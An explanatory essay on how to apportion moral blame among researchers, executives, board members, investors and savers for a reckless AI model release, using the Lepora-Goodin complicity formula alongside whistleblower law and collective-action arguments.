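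Acting together is hard because nobody wants to go first. Suppose 200 researchers train a company's models, and the company couldn't replace 80 of them within a year. A researcher who refuses alone to work on a dangerous model may lose their job and delay the model by a week. But the researchers could sign a confidential promise to refuse that takes effect only when 80 people have signed, so nobody would have to refuse until refusing would work. Someone who wanted the project stopped could then no longer justify not signing by saying that refusing alone would change nothing. They might still fear that the list would leak, or think that a less careful rival would take the lead.

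More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared in July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Because the request was for government action, the companies lost no labour and most signatories probably gave up little by signing.

Even so, a letter like this can make further action easier. A worried engineer who thought they were alone learns that hundreds of colleagues agree, and managers find it harder to dismiss the worry as one person's eccentricity. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer while they investigated what their agents had done, partly in response to the growing concern. But OpenAI began training a considerably more powerful model on 28 August. Signing is a reasonable first step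 for someone who shares the letter's fears, but it doesn't by itself justify going back to capabilities work.

### The OpenAI dismissals and whistleblower law

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

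Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. The researchers also said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the rules. A colleague who can't tell which disclosure got the three into trouble has a reason to avoid talking to evaluators at all, and outsiders rely on those evaluators for much of what they know.

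California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself. It covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects their reports to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who can investigate or correct the problem. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, which is a lower threshold than in most discussions of extinction.

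Social media posts and reports to a nonprofit like METR are not on that list. Coxon trained models and didn't report a specific breach, so the act probably would not have protected his post if he had tried to keep his job.

California also has a general law protecting employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, and federal law protects staff at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee of a listed AI company may therefore have clearer protection for reporting that it misled investors about a danger than for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, has called for more support for whistleblowers. Chen quotes her as saying that they deserve to be "protected, rewarded and heard".

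Private agreements can also silence people. Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI quietly, but found that departing staff risked losing shares worth millions of dollars unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the agreements became public in 2024. Someone who signed under that threat had some excuse for staying silent, though less if they were already rich. The executives who imposed the agreements were more to blame, because they used money to hide what outsiders needed to know.

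### Responsibility for work already done

Resigning ends a person's participation, but not the effects of what they did. The company keeps their code, their training methods and the people they trained. A researcher who develops a method in 2025 and leaves in 2026 has still contributed to a dangerous model that uses it in 2027. On Gardner's view, that contribution still counts. On Kutz's, the researcher no longer intends to do their part in what the company does next, so they have a stronger case that they aren't accountable for a later decision to release the model. They would remain accountable for what the company did while they were there.

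Under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice who changes their mind, such as someone who has lent a burglar a ladder, can't escape liability just by leaving. They must end their involvement before the crime and also undo the effect of their help, warn the police in time, or make some other proper effort to prevent the crime.

By that standard, a researcher who resigns quietly has done too little, at least if they think the company is about to do something seriously wrong. They can rarely undo their contribution, because nobody can remove one person's ideas from a trained model. But they can still warn people, testify, or help others defend against the system they helped build. Coxon's public warning comes much closer to a proper effort than quietly joining a rival company would, since the rival would gain the same skills.

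The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project during the war, once it was clear that Germany wouldn't get an atomic bomb. The United States still went on to bomb Japan. He later spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His departure is a reason to blame him less than those who stayed after the project had lost its original purpose. But his early work still helped the project, and Saunders, imagining himself as one of its physicists, expected to feel "some small share of the responsibility" for Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

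Safety researchers who leave a company have a duty to disclose their doubts if they wrote a reassuring report about a model and later came to question it, because the company may go on citing the report after they leave. They should tell the company first and, if it ignores them, tell anyone else who relies on the report and may lawfully be told.

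## Comparing seven positions on all the factors

A capabilities researcher usually knows more about a model's dangers than an early investor does, but an investor with a board seat has more say over its release. Deciding which of them deserves more blame requires weighing knowledge against power. Lepora and Goodin offer a formula for this.

### The formula

Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, quotes the formula from page 98 of their book. It makes "pro tanto blameworthiness for an act of complicity" a function of four things, which the book words as follows:

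- "Badness of principal wrongdoing". This is how bad the main wrong is, whoever is to blame for it.
- "Responsibility for contributory act". This depends on whether the person acted voluntarily. They must also have known, or have been able and obliged to find out, that they were contributing and that the main act was wrong.
- "Extent of contribution". This is roughly the percentage of the wrong's badness that the person's act might cause. The Shapley value and Chockler and Halpern's degree could each supply a figure, though not the same one.
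- "Extent of shared purpose with principal wrongdoer". This is how far the person wants what the wrongdoer wants.

Blameworthiness is a function of four factors, *f*(*B*, *R*, *C*, *S*). It is only pro tanto, so someone with a high score may still have been right to act.

The formula uses the badness of the wrong, not the guilt of the person who commits it. In *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, the blogger georgia15 reproduces an example in which Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. Similarly, an executive who bullies a tester into approving a dangerous model may be more to blame than the tester.

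The book doesn't specify how to combine the four terms, but some of its examples involve multiplying them. Brock quotes a passage about a postman who delivers mail for the Nazis. The postman's contribution is tiny, but the Holocaust was so bad that multiplying his contribution by its badness might still leave him with a good deal of blame. By that reasoning, even a support employee could be seriously to blame for helping to cause human extinction, if they met the conditions for responsibility.

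An online summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the function out as arithmetic:

blameworthiness = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

Someone with no responsibility therefore deserves no blame, however much they contributed.

### Where authority, knowledge, replaceability and money enter

Authority affects the contribution term, which includes a person's part in planning. In another of the book's examples, one scientist helps to plan a nuclear bomb, while another does a technical job purely for pay and to someone else's specification. Both are complicit, but only the first helped shape the plan. Authority can also bring special duties. georgia15 quotes the book as saying that when a swimmer drowns at a crowded beach, the lifeguard who did nothing is more to blame than the other competent swimmers. A trustee whose job is to watch for reckless decisions is in a similar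 position.

Knowledge belongs to the responsibility term, and so does culpable ignorance.

Replaceability affects another part of contribution, which Lepora and Goodin call "centrality". According to the extracts that georgia15 posted, they measure it by taking all the ways the wrong might happen and adding up the probabilities of those in which the person's act would be necessary. Suppose a reckless release could happen in three ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A specialist whose work is necessary in the 60% and 10% cases has a centrality of 70%. An ordinary programmer might be necessary only in the 10% case, where the company can't find a substitute in time, so being replaceable reduces the programmer's contribution but doesn't remove it.

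The formula has no separate term for financial stake, so a stake adds blame only through the other terms. Investing money counts as a contribution, and hoping that recklessness will pay off counts as a shared purpose. If owning shares makes someone avoid reading warnings, that affects what they should have known.

### The seven positions

Suppose a company recklessly releases a dangerous model despite internal warnings. The chief executive who ordered the release is a co-principal, which Lepora and Goodin regard as worse than being complicit, so the formula doesn't strictly apply. The table includes the chief executive anyway, to show how much less responsible the people in the other positions are.

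The ratings are illustrative judgements about a typical holder of each position, and individuals may differ greatly. "High" always means more reason for blame, so someone who is hard to replace gets a high rating on that factor. The badness of the release has no column because it is the same for everyone.

| Position | Size of contribution | Hard to replace | Authority | Knowledge | Shared purpose | Financial stake |
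|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher | Medium: one of many who build the model | Medium: scarce skills, but others apply | Low: carries out others' plans | High: sees what the model can do | High: wants a more powerful model | High: shares may be worth millions |
| Alignment researcher | Medium: good test results can help a release | Medium: scarce skills, but others apply | Low: can warn but not stop | High: studies the danger directly | Low: joined to reduce the danger | High: shares may be worth millions |
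| Support employee | Low: brings in a little revenue | Low: the company can soon hire another | Low: has no say in releases | Low: sees no test results | Medium: wants the product to sell | Medium: usually has fewer shares |
| Chief executive | High: orders the release | High: a successor might refuse | High: can stop the release | High: receives the warnings | High: chose the plan | High: often owns a large stake |
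| Board member | Medium: lets the release go ahead | Medium: has one vote among several | High: can help dismiss the chief executive | Medium: relies on executives' reports | Medium: wants success but must also oversee | Low: Anthropic's trustees should have none |
| Early investor | Medium: gave vital money, but years earlier | Medium: had few rivals at the time | Medium: may have a board seat | Medium: heard general warnings | Medium: wants growth, not this release | High: gains if the company grows |
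| Index-fund saver | Low: slightly supports the share price | Low: someone else would buy the shares | Low: the fund manager votes | Low: may not know they own shares | Low: wants a pension | Low: has a tiny part of their savings in it |

### Multiplying and adding

Scoring low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and leaving out financial stake for now, gives these results:

| Position | Factors multiplied | Factors added |
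|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 243 | 15 |
| Board member | 48 | 11 |
| Capabilities researcher | 36 | 11 |
| Early investor | 32 | 10 |
| Alignment researcher | 12 | 9 |
| Support employee | 2 | 6 |
| Index-fund saver | 1 | 5 |

The seven positions rank in nearly the same order whether the factor scores are added or multiplied, except that adding puts the board member level with the capabilities researcher. The gaps between positions are very different, though. Adding gives the saver a third of the chief executive's score, which is hard to believe of someone who may never have heard of the company. Multiplying fits this case better, because it assigns very little blame to someone who scores low on every factor.

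Counting financial stake as a sixth factor changes the order more than switching from multiplying to adding does. Multiplying then gives the capabilities researcher 108, the early investor 96 and the board member 48, the same as before. Adding also puts the researcher and the investor ahead of the board member. Anyone who thinks profit is blameworthy in itself will therefore rank these three differently from someone who thinks it matters only as a motive.

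Reversals are clearer when the people are less typical. The next table uses the formula's own terms to score a junior researcher who knows the danger and dreads it, and an investor who led an early funding round, wants the company to win and has never asked about the risks. A score of 0 means no responsibility.

| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
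| Knowing junior researcher | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Investor who could not have known | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Investor who should have asked | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 7 |

If the investor had no way of knowing about the danger, multiplying the factors ranks the researcher as more to blame, while adding them ranks the investor higher. Adding gives the wrong result here, because people aren't to blame for a danger they couldn't have discovered. But an incurious investor could usually have discovered it by asking, especially at a company whose founders talk about extinction in public. Even a little responsibility for not asking makes the investor more to blame than the researcher under both methods. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how much an investor ought to find out.

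In the summary's arithmetic, shared purpose hardly matters once the wrong is catastrophic, because the formula multiplies contribution, but not purpose, by badness. Suppose an alignment researcher and a capabilities researcher have the same responsibility (3) and contribution (2), but shared purposes of 1 and 3. If the badness of the wrong is 1, they score 9 and 15. If it is 100, they score 603 and 609. Someone who thinks intentions matter just as much in a catastrophe should multiply purpose by badness too. Otherwise, meaning well barely reduces an alignment researcher's score, and they have to rely on the good their work does.

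### Whom experts think should deal with the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their own. It ran for three rounds in late 2025, and experts rated responsibility from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

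Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI typically received 2 or 3, although the experts thought this group and AI users were the most vulnerable.

The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation to act, ability to act and causal influence over the harm, so these ratings don't rank blame. A regulator could score 5 for a risk that a company created, but deserve blame only if it neglected its duty. The experts also rated whole organisations and groups, with no category for investors or individual employees, so their answers can't show whether a researcher is more responsible than a director. Saeri and colleagues point out that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data wouldn't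 settle. The panel may also have been unusually worried about AI, since some experts had put themselves forward.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 200 large companies, compared these ratings with what companies acknowledge in public documents. Of the 100 largest companies in the world, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among the 13 general-purpose developers in the top 100, 85% acknowledged discrimination by AI but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. None of the 100 acknowledged the danger that competition leads companies to release unsafe systems.

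A company may manage a risk without disclosing it, so silence doesn't prove neglect. But investors have a better excuse for not knowing about a danger if the company's documents never mention it. The sample included only companies that were publicly traded in December 2025, which leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Too many people to hold responsible

If so many people score above zero, AI may produce too much responsibility instead of too little. Maximilian Kiener argues for this view in *AI and Responsibility*, against the idea that learning machines leave nobody responsible. Kiener focuses on answerability, which means owing other people an explanation of one's conduct. On this account, someone is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

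Kiener starts from the case of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed software that mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, and the owner, Dan, fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither choice would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer. Testers, interface designers and executives, whose jobs all include guarding against accidents, might owe them one too.

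This creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical, while picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. Part of Kiener's solution is that people can volunteer to answer, which makes it fair to start with them.

Kiener's argument shows that a catastrophe would leave many people with something to explain. It doesn't show that many would deserve blame, because the lorry driver deserves none. It also fits employees better than savers, who may have no particular obligation to guard against what a company in their fund does. The dilemma is less severe if responsibility comes in degrees, because starting an inquiry with the chief executive would then not be arbitrary. Kiener allows that it may be right to question the more responsible people first.

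### The company as the responsible agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a company can be an agent in its own right, with judgements that differ from those of its members. Suppose a company's three directors may release a model only if its tests were adequate and its safeguards work, and they vote on each question separately. Ana thinks the tests were adequate but the safeguards don't work. Omar thinks the safeguards work but the tests were inadequate. Carla thinks both conditions are met. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model, although two directors think it shouldn't.

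If the release is reckless, the company seems more clearly at fault than Ana or Omar. An objector could conclude that ranking individuals leaves out the agent that did wrong.

The best reply is that blaming the company doesn't excuse its members, and Pettit doesn't think corporate responsibility replaces theirs. Ana and Omar could have pointed out that most of the board opposed the release, and the directors could have changed their voting procedure. A company also can't feel guilt or go to prison, and its shareholders, including savers who had no part in the decision, bear the cost of any fine. Still, the objection explains why the individual scores might look too small for the damage, since some of the fault may lie in how the company combines people's judgements.

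Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, also distinguish the scope of a group member's blame from its degree. The table measures only degree. Scope is the set of contributions a person is to blame for, including other people's. It grows when members share intentions, influence one another and have common knowledge of what they are doing. Two researchers who plan a project together could each be to blame for the other's part, whereas two strangers who hold the same index fund would not be.

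### Blaming people instead of structures

Iris Marion Young worried that blaming particular people for an unjust process lets everyone else think they have no part in it. Francine Banner, who has practised and taught criminal law, makes a related complaint in *Beyond Complicity* that accusations of complicity have so far been better at implicating "supporting players" than at deterring autocrats. While running a programme that offered college courses in a women's prison, she saw how accomplice charges affected women who had helped a boyfriend commit a crime.

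The structural pressures on AI companies include competition between developers, pay in shares, and index rules that make funds buy the companies' stock. If a reckless chief executive resigns, a successor under the same pressures may act in much the same way. Public anger at individual engineers could also leave those pressures unchanged.

This is a good argument against relying on blame to make AI safer, but a weaker one against comparing people's responsibility, because the comparison can protect people in supporting roles by showing how little power they have. Banner also thinks that investigating complicity can expose links between distant people and organisations, and notes that lawyers have used the concept against companies over the opioid crisis. People also maintain structures, as when an executive lobbies against industry-wide safety rules and so helps maintain the pressure that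 they later offer as an excuse.

### False precision

The scores above may look more exact than they are, because nobody can measure shared purpose to the nearest whole number. The book review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* notes the pair's "penchant for formulas" and finds the framework "a bit clunky", though helpful for thinking through a hard choice. Lepora and Goodin present the formula as a "decision heuristic", meaning a rough aid to judgement.

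The choice of numbers can change the results even when nothing about the people changes. If medium counts as 3 and high as 10, the capabilities researcher overtakes the board member under multiplication, by 900 to 810, and the alignment researcher overtakes the early investor under addition, by 18 to 15.

Some rankings hold under any scoring that rewards higher ratings, though someone could still dispute the ratings themselves. In every column, the chief executive rates at least as high as everyone else, the capabilities researcher rates at least as high as the alignment researcher, and the saver rates no higher than anyone. The board member has more authority than the capabilities researcher but less knowledge, so ranking those two requires a judgment about which matters more that no scoring system can provide.
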